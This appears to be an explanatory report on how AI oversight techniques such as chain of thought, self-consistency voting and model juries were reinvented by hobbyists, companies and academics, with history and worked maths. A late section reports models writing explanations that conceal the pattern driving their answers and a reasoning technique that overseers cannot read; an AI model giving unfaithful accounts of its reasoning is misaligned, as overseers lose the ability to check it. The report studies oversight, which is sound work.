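# Independent reinvention of AI oversight techniques by hobbyists, companies and academics

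## What the techniques are and what counts as independent reinvention

An oversight mechanism is a procedure for checking whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. Since about 2020, people on hobby forums, in company laboratories and at universities have come up with several such procedures for language models more than once, often with no visible sign that one group had heard of another. It is harder than it looks to establish whether they worked independently. Sociologists of science have argued over similar cases for a century, and their arguments apply here once it is clear what the techniques are and who was working on them.

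### Language models and their errors

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the training task as predicting masked or future words, and the program's output in such a task as a distribution over a vocabulary. This distribution gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The user supplies a prompt, the text to which the model responds, which may include a question, instructions or a worked example. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, computes a new distribution and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

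Language models usually generate answers by sampling, which means drawing at random from the distribution that the model assigns to possible answers. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ, and one unlucky token early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong. Many models also write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before the final answer. These extra steps create more opportunities for errors, but also more chances for a reader to spot them.

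Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how often a model is wrong. A model that gets 870 of 1,000 questions right scores 87%. This score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't help somebody judge whether a single new answer is right, and wrong answers read as fluently as right ones. A human expert can check an answer, but this is slow and expensive, and there may be no expert available for a long program or an unfamiliar proof. These limits make checks that a computer can run by itself appealing.

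### One question, four checks

A bus sets off with 23 passengers, and at each of three stops 4 people get off and 6 get on. How many are on board after the third stop? The answer is 29. A careless solver might get 25 by counting only one stop, or 41 by forgetting that people get off.

Self-consistency means sampling several chains of thought from one model and returning the most common final answer. If seven of ten runs of the bus problem end in 29, two in 25 and one in 41, the user gets 29.

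In LLM-as-judge, a large language model (LLM) scores or compares model outputs. Given the bus problem and the answer 25, the judge might score the answer 2 out of 10. Given the answers 25 and 29 side by side, it might rate 29 as better.

A model jury, often called a council in products, combines the separate verdicts of several models by vote or average. If two of three models reject the answer 25 and one accepts it, the jury rejects it.

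Critique produces a written objection and a new draft. In self-critique, a model reviews and revises its own answer, while in cross-model critique, one model reviews another's answer. The reviewer would point out that the calculation behind the answer 25 covers only one stop, and the revised answer would be 29.

All four techniques can fail, most obviously when every run or every model makes the same mistake. They also overlap, which matters when deciding whether two people invented the same thing. Suppose a programmer puts the bus problem to three different models and keeps the majority answer. This procedure takes a vote, as self-consistency does, and uses a panel of models, as a jury does. Strictly, it is neither, because self-consistency draws all its answers from one model and a jury votes on verdicts about an answer. By October 2026 the main ingredients were textbook material. Xiao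 and Zhu's chapter on prompting has a section each on chain of thought, self-refinement and ensembling (combining several outputs).

### Hobbyists, companies and academics

Hobbyists publish posts, videos and code. In return they get attention, thanks, other people's improvements and occasionally a job, and nobody expects a bibliography. Companies release products and publish reports. Customers pay for a feature that works, whoever thought of it first, and a company may have good commercial reasons to say little about how the feature works.

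Academics publish papers, and being first matters a great deal to them. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) attributed scientists' secrecy about early work, bitter quarrels over priority, and frequent premature publications to stake a claim to the value their profession places on originality.

Universities and companies can reach the same result at the same time. The innovation researcher Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, examined 39 discoveries that academic and industrial teams had made simultaneously. He finds such pairs by searching for papers that later papers cite side by side, so his method misses any discovery that one team shared only in a forum post or built into a product without explanation. Bikard also explains, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the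 Zeitgeist*, that science allows several teams to share credit for a discovery, while the patent system gives the whole reward to one.

The three communities are better understood as places to publish than as kinds of people, since one person may publish in all three. Andrej Karpathy, who built a council of models as a weekend project, and Eric Jang, who wrote about self-critique on a personal blog, were both professional researchers. Readers therefore can't tell from an informal format how much of the literature the writer had read.

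### Why several people find the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an article listing nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, oxygen and the telegraph. According to Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, the point of such lists is that once an invention is close to existing knowledge, several people are likely to think of it at about the same time. Critics attacked the list for being vague about what makes two discoveries the same, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Ogburn and Thomas had acknowledged that they could not always tell where one contribution stopped and another began, and in doubtful cases they followed the standard histories.

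The sociologist Robert Merton, who called such cases "multiples" and discoveries made only once "singletons", took the argument much further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which makes singletons the cases that need explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose results stayed unknown after his death until other people found them again. Merton also noted that scientists worry about priority, which makes sense only if they expect someone else to make the same discovery. In Brooke's summary of the argument, singletons are multiples that the first discoverer forestalled.

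The argument is attractive but hard to test, because a scientist who drops a project after reading a rival's result leaves little trace. Almost any discovery made only once can therefore be explained as one that others would have made if they hadn't been forestalled. Merton himself saw a related gap in the evidence, since historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. He also noted that several people had reached the theory independently, and he listed Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among them.

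Chance offers another explanation. Suppose that *n* people are looking for something and that each has a small probability *p* of finding it alone. The number who succeed then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *np*:

P(*k* people succeed) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

With λ = 1, nobody succeeds in 37% of cases, exactly one person does in another 37%, two do in 18%, and three or more do in the remaining 8%. Multiples are therefore common, and pairs outnumber triplets, even though no discovery is inevitable. The psychologist Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own papers, that in 1978 he compared this model with the multiples that Merton, and Ogburn and Thomas, had collected. The model accounted for almost all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had. He concluded that a large share of possible discoveries fail altogether, which counts against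 the view that progress is inevitable. A larger study in 1979, with 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, gave the most support to chance, somewhat less to the zeitgeist (the intellectual climate of a period), and the least to individual genius.

The good fit does not rule out the zeitgeist as an influence, however. A new instrument draws more people to a problem and improves each one's odds, so *n* and *p* both rise, but the counts still follow a Poisson curve, with a higher λ. In his later work, Simonton combined the explanations, treating chance as the primary cause and logic, genius and zeitgeist as influences that help or constrain it.

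A shared enabling cause seems especially plausible for language models. Bikard notes that the frontier of science and technology varies little even over great distances, and that people hundreds of miles apart can share a way of seeing a problem. Users of language models also type into the same few systems and run into the same failures, sometimes in the same week. They don't need a laboratory to try a prompt ten times. In the chance model's terms, *n* is enormous and *p* is not very small.

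The less flattering explanation is that people borrow ideas without recording the source. Someone hears or reads an idea, forgets where it came from, and later thinks of it again. Clancy's review makes this more likely than enthusiasts for simultaneous discovery tend to allow, because it finds that such discoveries are rare among ordinary papers. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. From this, Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5% per project. A study of protein structures, a field where researchers deposit their results before publication, found a rate of 2.9%.

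The other finding is that scientists' citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85% after the First World War began, and the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year. This suggests that much of the resemblance between their work in peacetime came from contact, because scientists who were reaching the same ideas independently should have kept doing so after contact fell.

It is uncertain how far these figures apply to AI oversight techniques. They describe projects that took trained people months or years, whereas someone can think of a new way to prompt a model and try it in an afternoon. Clancy also thinks duplication is more common for ideas that people can see will be important. Still, a claim of independent reinvention needs more evidence than the existence of two similar techniques.

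### A test for the cases

Four verdicts cover most of what can have happened when a technique appears twice.

| Verdict | What happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent invention | A person arrived at the technique without having learned of an earlier version | A dated record of the work, good grounds for thinking that no earlier version had reached the person, and the same procedure |
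| Parallel work from a shared source | Two people learned part of the technique from the same place and took the same next step, unaware of each other | Dates for both, contact with the common source but not with each other, and the same next step |
| Acknowledged adaptation | A person knew an earlier version, changed it and gave credit | A citation, link or thanks, and an identifiable change in the procedure |
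| Renaming of an older method | A person who had met an older method used it under a new name, with no change that matters | An older dated description, contact with it, and the same procedure once the vocabulary is set aside |

A shared source counts against independence only if it contains part of the technique. If the existence of language models counted, no case would be independent. A new name alone does not show that someone renamed an existing method, because a person who has never heard of the method will naturally call it something else.

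Dates are the easiest evidence to get, because code repositories record when each change was made, and posts, videos and papers are dated. These dates show when an idea became public, though a company may have used it privately for a year before that. Recollections are weaker evidence. Merton's rule of thumb was that if a biography says its subject didn't care about getting credit for being first, it will probably describe a fight over that credit a few pages later.

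Judging whether two techniques use the same procedure requires comparing their steps: what goes in, how many models take part, what they vote on or write, and what comes out. Labels are a poor guide, as the earlier example of the programmer with three models and a bus problem shows.

The hard part of judging independence is establishing whether someone had seen an earlier version of the technique. A reply, a shared employer or an unusual phrase may show that they had. Evidence that they hadn't is nearly always indirect, and the best kind is that the earlier version was still secret when the later work began. Without either kind of evidence, the question has to stay open, even if the dates strongly suggest an answer.

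A missing citation does not show that someone reinvented a technique independently. The writer may not have known of the earlier work, but may also have forgotten it, assumed the idea was common knowledge, or been making a video, where few people cite anything. Merton quotes a letter in which the surgeon William Halsted describes showing Anton Wölfler, a colleague in Vienna, how to use cocaine as an anaesthetic. Wölfler had declared it useless in surgery, but before Halsted left the city, Wölfler published an enthusiastic newspaper article about it without mentioning him. A historian who had the article but not the letter might well have counted two independent discoverers.

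Better indexing helps only up to a point. Garfield (2004) recalls that one goal of his Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication, and that he often found examples by looking for overlapping references. This method doesn't work on forum posts, which usually have no references. Even when a paper cites earlier work, the citation doesn't prove that the author built on it. The author may have found the earlier work only while writing up the results, or because a reviewer pointed to it, and the finished paper will look exactly like an adaptation.

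## Step-by-step answers: game players in 2020, research papers from 2021

Self-consistency depends on chain of thought, which is not an oversight mechanism by itself. Chain of thought is also the best-documented case of hobbyists discovering a technique first. In July 2020, people playing a text adventure found that a character in the game could do sums that the underlying model usually got wrong, if the player had the character work through them step by step. Research papers on this effect appeared from 2021.

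### The players

The game was AI Dungeon, which the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019. A player types what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Simonite (2021) reports in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* that the AI company OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful model in the summer of 2020. That model was GPT-3, which paying players could select under the name Dragon, while the free version still ran on GPT-2.

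GPT-3 wrote fluent stories but failed at most multiplication. Players got around this by writing a conversation in which a fictional character explained the working one step at a time. The fullest record of this comes from Gwern Branwen, an essayist and early GPT-3 user who keeps a large annotated archive on language models. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) dates the discovery to July 2020 and reports that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely.

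The posts appear in Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list ordered from newest to oldest. Three entries near the bottom come from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a board for video games. In one, players talk to Holo the Wise Wolf, a character from a Japanese fantasy series. In another, Lilly from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo* does arithmetic. These entries are dated only by year. Two tweets by a user called kleptid can be dated more precisely, to 17 July 2020. Twitter encodes the time of posting in each tweet's ID, which puts these two at 10:15 and 12:12 UTC. In the second, kleptid reported teaching GPT-3 to run through possible answers and check each one.

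On the same day, Gwern (2020) tweeted a reminder to GPT-3 users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A wrong answer may only mean that the user hasn't found the right prompt, and Gwern added that this had explained the overwhelming majority of GPT-3's apparent failures.

Including the intermediate steps in the text helped, but inventing a clever character was not enough. One player offered a character $1,000 to learn how to balance parentheses. The player mostly got sentences saying that the character had written the correct answer on a blackboard, and never got the answer itself.

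The most careful early write-up is Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He ran two copies of the game, one to split the first number off the list and the other to keep a running total, and carried the results between them. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, though he twice had to ask for a new response because the first was not an answer. GPT-3 did worse with larger numbers. It added 38 to 455 and got 483 because it did not carry the 1, and it later gave 1,241 as the sum of 115 and 23.

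Readers of the post raised two problems that still apply to such demonstrations. One pointed out that the human does much of the work in writing the prompt. Others tried to reproduce the results and couldn't. The game may have contributed to these failures, since Latitude had tuned its version of GPT-3 on text adventures and limited its context to about the last 1,000 tokens.

Robertson called his idea "un-original" and claimed only that the implementation was the first he knew of. "Amplification" was already a term in alignment research for getting more out of a model by dividing a question among several copies of it. His post therefore looks like an adaptation of a known proposal, which makes it weak evidence that he independently invented what the 4chan players had found. Another user, blixt, reported on the forum Hacker News in 2020 that it helped to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue"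 in parentheses. blixt may have discovered this independently or picked it up from the 4chan players.

The players discovered the trick in July 2020 and Google's paper came out in January 2022, but many retellings get the years wrong. Nolan, in *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did*, puts the players in 2022 and the paper in January 2024. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* gives 2022 and 2023. The error matters because a player who discovered the trick in mid-2022 would have done so after the paper came out.

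### Why writing out the steps helps

Gwern explains the effect with a toy model. Suppose a problem takes *n* steps, the solver gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake spoils the rest. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = *p*^*n*

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all five steps of a problem right about 59% of the time (0.9^5). At 99% per step, that rises to about 95%. The gap widens with longer problems, and for ten steps the figures are 35% and 90%. A modest improvement in each step therefore makes the final answer much more reliable, and Gwern guesses that getting the same gain from a plain prompt might take a model more than ten times the size.

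The formula doesn't explain why writing should make each step more reliable. In the example of the bus that starts with 23 passengers and gains two at each of three stops, a model that answers at once has to produce 29 straight after reading the question. A model that writes out its working produces 25 first and can then read that number when it does the next sum. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern speculates that models like GPT-3 have no memory to carry forward from one token to the next except their own output, so they have to write down intermediate results. They don't do this unprompted because they are trained to imitate ordinary writing, in which people seldom show their working. On this view, the fictional teacher or wise wolf helped by making a slow explanation the natural continuation of the text.

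The toy model is too strict in one respect, because a mistake in a written chain can be corrected if someone notices it. In one case from Robertson's transcripts, GPT-3 calculated 0 plus 4 as 5, Robertson pointed out the mistake, and it got the sum right on the next attempt.

Small models gain little from answering step by step, since they make too many errors in individual steps. Gwern puts the threshold at around 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If that is roughly right, nobody could have found the trick in the GPT-2 version of the game, and the players found it within weeks of getting a large enough model. The timing fits very well with the idea that a shared cause made the separate discoveries possible.

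### The research papers

Researchers had made a computer write out its reasoning before the players did. Gwern's directory goes back to a 2017 paper by Wang Ling and colleagues, who trained a program to write a rationale while solving algebra problems. The players showed that a general-purpose model would do this with no extra training if a user asked in the right way.

According to Gwern, EleutherAI, a volunteer research group organised online, was the first to rediscover the trick after the game players, and several academic groups followed. Gwern gives no date for EleutherAI's version, but the academic versions are easier to date. Each of them changed the procedure.

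In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" on tasks such as adding long numbers and working out what a short computer program would do. They also compared these models with others that had to answer directly, which no player had done systematically.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the technique its lasting name in January 2022 with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Without any extra training, they put a few worked examples into the prompt and compared the results with those from the same examples without the working. Including the working raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of grade-school maths problems from 18% to 57%. Wei's team also tested models of many sizes and found that the small ones did not benefit, which agrees with Gwern's account.

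In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the worked examples were unnecessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer, and its score on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 18% to 79%.

Of the three procedures, Kojima's is the closest to what the players did, because both rely on a request in plain words rather than on training or worked examples. Nye's is the furthest. The papers did more than rename the players' technique. They showed how often a method works, on which problems and for which models, which a screenshot of one correct sum can't show.

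It is much harder to say whether the researchers had heard of the players. The idea certainly spread among enthusiasts. One user who got GPT-3 to work out whether a string of digits contained an odd number of 1s credited an AI Dungeon example as the inspiration, so that case is an acknowledged adaptation. There is no comparable evidence linking the game to the laboratories. Gwern puts "rediscovered" in quotation marks, which hints at doubt about how independent the later versions were but doesn't show that there was any contact. The researchers might also have arrived at the idea without the players, since schoolteachers have long told children to show their working, and anyone who wants a model to do maths is likely to try the same thing.

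Alex Reisner brought the story to a wide audience in April 2026 with an article in *The Atlantic*, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'". His own summary of the article goes further than its headline and describes the AI industry as "just copying" the gamers' trick. The dates support the headline, at least for prompting, but the copying claim needs evidence that the people who built the industry's systems had seen the players' work. Robertson doesn't seem to have sought credit. He is now a PhD student at Stanford who remembers little about the episode and has no interest in fame, according to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of Reisner's article.

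*Chain-of-thought reasoning*, a page in Andy Matuschak's public notes last updated in January 2024, leaves out the players and dates the discovery to the Google paper. Matuschak points out that the GPT-3 paper had come out 19 months earlier, and takes this as a sign that nobody can reliably measure what a model can do before its release. His conclusion still holds, since the players also made their discovery after release. But users found the ability in less than two months, so most of the delay was the further year and a half before a paper made it widely known.

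### Was the idea kept quiet?

Some people think the year-and-a-half gap was partly deliberate. In a LessWrong argument about whether safety-minded researchers should publicise what models can do, one side said chain of thought had stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for "a few years" and "was kept from spreading for a significant amount of time". They said they had heard this from several sources, and cited Gwern's Reddit comments.

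A sceptic in the same discussion doubted nearly all of it, saying that people inside the laboratories had talked about step-by-step answers many times, that the method became popular when models became good enough to use it, and that the researchers behind the well-known maths results had not taken it from a game.

The claim poorly describes what happened in public. The interval was 18 months, not a few years, and during that time anyone could read kleptid's tweets, Robertson's post and blixt's comment. Gwern had also highlighted the discovery on a widely read page about GPT-3. Some individuals may still have decided not to promote the idea, but such decisions leave little evidence, and the case for them rests on second-hand reports. Limited access explains the slow spread at least as well. In 2020 most people could use GPT-3 only through a paid game account or an invitation from OpenAI,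 and the trick did not work on smaller models. The sceptic's account also has a gap, because private conversations inside laboratories are as hard to date as private decisions to stay silent.

### A weaker claim about the same game

A LessWrong user also recalled that AI Dungeon's players had created the helpful AI assistant, the character that most chatbots now play, before the AI company Anthropic proposed it in a 2021 paper. The user said the paper may have been the first published proposal for such a character. But as the user remembered it, one of the game's most popular custom scenarios began by introducing a conversation between a human and a friendly, very helpful, advanced AI. The user remembered making one in the summer of 2020 and said the game had allowed custom scenarios since December 2019.

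The recollection is plausible, and the second date matches the game's launch. But it is one person's memory, written down years later, with no saved scenario or screenshot to support it. The arithmetic story would be just as hard to verify if kleptid had not tweeted and nobody had kept the 4chan threads. Even a dated scenario would be weaker evidence than the tweets, because friendly talking computers were common in science fiction long before 2019. The players and Anthropic could easily have drawn on the same source without knowing of each other.

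### Reasoning as something to inspect

Step-by-step writing was a prompting trick in 2020 and has since become part of how companies train models. Models trained specifically to reason were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In May 2026, one such model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

Step-by-step answers are useful for oversight because a person or a second model reading the working can catch slips in a calculation, and may also notice that a model plans to take a shortcut its user would not accept. This works only to the extent that the text reflects what the model is doing. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote explanations that justified the choice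 without mentioning the pattern.

A newer worry is that models may stop writing out their reasoning. In September 2026 Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. The model passes its internal numbers through the same layers of the network repeatedly before it produces a word. GPT-3 had to write out intermediate results because it had nowhere else to keep them. A model that can keep them in its internal numbers has less need to write them down, and an overseer can't read those numbers as sentences.

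## Sampling many answers and keeping the most common one

Self-consistency is a way to catch a model's mistakes without reading its reasoning, by sampling many answers and keeping the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google named the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) and found that it made language models much better at maths. They posted the paper in March 2022, two months after Wei's paper on chain of thought. Speech recognition researchers had been choosing outputs in much the same way since the 1990s, under the name minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues proved in *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) that self-consistency is a special case of MBR decoding.

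### The procedure

Self-consistency takes three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt with a few worked examples, each including its chain of thought.
2. Sample *m* outputs for the new question. Each contains some reasoning and a final answer.
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

In one test question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. Wang and colleagues first had Google's LaMDA model answer by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. It multiplied $2 by the seven eggs Janet had used instead of the nine she had left, and got $14. Five sampled outputs gave $26, $18, $14, $18 and $18, so the most common answer was $18.

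As a formula, the chosen answer is

*a*_best = argmax over *a* of Σᵢ 1[*aᵢ* = *a*], for *i* = 1 to *m*

Here *aᵢ* is the final answer of sample *i*, and the bracket is 1 if that answer equals *a* and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the number of votes for *a*, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes. For Janet's eggs, the sums are 3 for $18 and 1 each for $14 and $26.

A program has to find the final answer in each output. Wang's team took the first number after the words "The answer is" and broke ties by choosing the answer that had appeared first. They also tried giving more weight to outputs to which the model assigned a higher probability, but this did no better than a plain count. The method requires more runs of the model, but no training, second model or human labels.

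### When the most common answer is right

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6, and three samples vote. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over three independent samples is right 64.8% of the time, a small gain for three times the compute. Five samples raise the figure to 68.3%, and 41 samples raise it to about 90%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote over three samples is right 35.2% of the time, and extra samples make it worse.

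When a question has many possible answers, the most common one can be correct even if most runs are wrong. In the earlier bus problem, suppose 40% of runs give the correct answer, 29, and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets about 10% of the votes, well behind 29.

But suppose the model often counts only one stop, so that 45% of runs give 25, 40% give the correct answer, 29, and the remaining 15% are spread across other answers. With 40 samples, 29 still comes out ahead by luck about a third of the time, but with 1,000 samples it does so only about 4% of the time. A bigger sample gives a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which in this case is wrong.

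So voting depends on how errors are distributed. It assumes, as Wang and colleagues hypothesize, that correct lines of reasoning agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. This assumption fails when a mistake is easy to make. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. A man buys three packs of trading cards at $1,800 each and finds cards worth $6,500 in them. When asked for his profit, the model most often answered $6,500, because most of its solutions didn't subtract the $5,400 he paid.

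### What voting gained

The Google team sampled 40 answers to each question and compared the most common one with a single greedy answer. An early version of the paper covers three models (LaMDA, Google's much larger PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3), and the final version adds a fourth. The main test was GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems that Wei's team had used. Voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4% and LaMDA's from 17.1% to 27.7%. Gains on common-sense questions were generally smaller. On one benchmark, PaLM rose from 79.0% to 80.7%.

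These comparisons set 40 runs against one, so some of the gain comes from the extra computing. A fairer comparison is with other methods that use the same number of runs. Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt ten times, took a greedy answer each time and kept the most common one, which scored 19.6% on GSM8K. Keeping the most common of ten sampled answers from one unshuffled prompt scored 24.3%. Accuracy improved little beyond 40 samples.

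Varying the prompt helps if each prompt is also sampled several times. Li and colleagues tried several ways of getting 100 votes from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Drawing all 100 from a single prompt gave 76.7% accuracy on GSM8K, drawing 20 from each of five prompts gave 80.0%, and drawing one from each of 100 prompts gave 73.0%.

Voting also made up for bad prompts. When Wang's team replaced the numbers in the worked examples with random ones, so that the sums no longer made sense, LaMDA's single-answer score fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. Taking the most common of 40 answers raised the score to 23.4%, higher than a single answer from the correct prompt.

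They also found that on GSM8K, the larger the share of samples that gave the winning answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. This may be more useful for oversight than the higher score, because someone checking a new answer has no answer key but can see whether 38 of 40 runs agreed or only 12.

Agreement among samples becomes a less reliable sign of a correct answer as problems get harder. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, drew four samples per problem from small open models. On GSM8K, an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time, an answer with two 51.1%, and an answer with three 77.8%. On JEEBench, a much harder set of maths questions from an Indian entrance exam, the four samples seldom all agreed, and 46.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

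### Other votes in 2021 and 2022

OpenAI, which created GSM8K, had also used voting earlier. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (October 2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest estimate. This let a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

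Near the end, the paper improves on this by taking the most common final answer among the top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200. The paper describes the method in one paragraph and doesn't name it.

Wang and colleagues knew Cobbe's paper, since they used its benchmark and presented self-consistency as a simpler alternative to its verifier. That makes it hard to call their vote independent of Cobbe's, although their discussion of related work doesn't mention the earlier vote, and a citation doesn't show whether they had noticed the paragraph about it. They did make a real change by dropping the verifier and counting every sample's answer. Cobbe's results would not have encouraged this, because voting among a few selected samples had worked better than voting among many.

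Programs need a different kind of vote because two correct programs rarely match word for word. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that DeepMind announced in February 2022, ran its sampled programs on the same inputs, grouped those that produced the same outputs, and submitted programs from the largest groups. Contest rules allowed several attempts, so AlphaCode did not have to choose a single program, but the size of a group worked as a vote count. The full paper came out in *Science* in December 2022.

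In April 2022, a month after the self-consistency paper, Freda Shi and colleagues published *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*. They too sampled programs, ran them and compared the results to choose one. Unlike the Google team, they called their method minimum Bayes risk decoding and cited a 1977 statistics textbook by Bickel and Doksum. By this report's test, their method is an acknowledged adaptation.

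Three groups thus settled on using agreement between samples within about three months of each other. Publication dates this close together are weak evidence about whether one group influenced another, because the projects must have overlapped. A plausible shared cause is that models had recently become good enough for repeated attempts to include some correct answers.

### The older method

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into an actual output. The obvious rule is to return the most probable output, but this can be a poor choice if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a speech recogniser is unsure which of three sentences it heard:

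| Sentence | Probability | Expected number of wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Meet Ann at nine | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Greet Dan at five | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Meet Dan at five | 0.3 | 1.1 |

"Meet Ann at nine" is the most probable sentence, but if it is wrong, two or three of its words are wrong. "Meet Dan at five" differs by one word from "Greet Dan at five", which has probability 0.3, and by two words from "Meet Ann at nine", which has probability 0.4. Its expected number of wrong words is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. A user who wants as few wrong words as possible should choose "Meet Dan at five".

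MBR decoding applies this reasoning in general. For an input *x*, it returns the output *y′* with the lowest expected error, or risk:

*ŷ* = argmin over *y′* of Σ L(*y*, *y′*) p(*y* | *x*)

The sum runs over every possible output *y*. L(*y*, *y′*) is the error from returning *y′* when *y* is correct, and p(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to *y*. A language model has far too many possible outputs to add up, so in practice people draw *m* samples and average over those:

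R(*y′*) ≈ (1/*m*) Σⱼ L(*yⱼ*, *y′*)

Bertsch and colleagues trace the principle of minimising expected error to Daniel Bernoulli's work of 1738. The first uses they list in language processing are in parsing (1996), speech recognition (1997) and machine translation (2004). Many of these early systems worked with a compact graph of candidate sentences, and some needed elaborate algorithms to calculate the expected error across all the candidates. Later systems mostly compare a short list of finished texts, which makes them look much more like a vote.

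### Why the two methods are the same

The proof is short. Treat each sample as a final answer and throw away the reasoning. Then define the error as 0 if two answers match exactly and 1 if they don't. If *c*(*a*) of the *m* samples end in answer *a*, the other *m* − *c*(*a*) each add 1 to its total error, so its estimated risk is

R(*a*) = (*m* − *c*(*a*)) / *m* = 1 − *c*(*a*)/*m*

The most common answer therefore has the lowest risk, and self-consistency returns that answer. In the bus example from the start of the report, 29 got seven of the ten votes, so its risk is 0.3, compared with 0.8 for 25 and 0.9 for 41.

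Bertsch and colleagues also give a version that keeps the full outputs but compares only their final answers. Comparing whole texts would not work, because two chains of thought are almost never identical, so nearly every sample would get a single vote.

The result explains why Wang and colleagues found in experiments that voting works better with random samples than with the outputs of beam search, a procedure that looks for high-probability text. The vote count approximates the model's probabilities, and a search that favours some outputs distorts it. By the same logic, Bertsch and colleagues suggest that sampling with no adjustments might beat the best published self-consistency scores, though they did not test this.

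However, the proof does not show that the answer is true, because MBR decoding minimises error measured against the model's own probabilities. If 45% of runs give 25 and 40% give 29, it returns 25, like the vote, even if the correct answer is 29.

### What happened to the name

The early version of the self-consistency paper lists several ways of sampling from a language model but doesn't mention MBR decoding. Wang and colleagues added MBR decoding to their list of decoding strategies in the final version, but they didn't say that their own method is an instance of it. Before the end of 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the connection in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used majority voting, noted that Wang's team called it self-consistency, and described it as similar to more general techniques such as MBR decoding, citing Kumar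 and Byrne's 2004 translation paper. The comparison was one sentence in a methods section, and it was a weaker claim than the one Bertsch's team proved a year later.

Self-consistency has clear prior art in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, but it is uncertain whether Wang's team reinvented the older method or renamed it. The early version of their paper does not mention MBR decoding, which suggests that they either learned of it late or had not seen the connection. But they might also have known it as a translation technique and left it out because it seemed to belong to a different subject. Their contribution was to apply the vote to written-out reasoning, where many different routes can lead to one short answer, and to measure how much that helped.

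Use of the old name had fallen well before self-consistency appeared. Bertsch and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, for phrases connected with MBR decoding and plotted the share of papers that used them each year from 2000 to 2022. They put the peak around 2009 in their text but in the mid-2010s in their graph's caption. The graph tracks wording, so it doesn't show whether people gave up the method or used it under another name.

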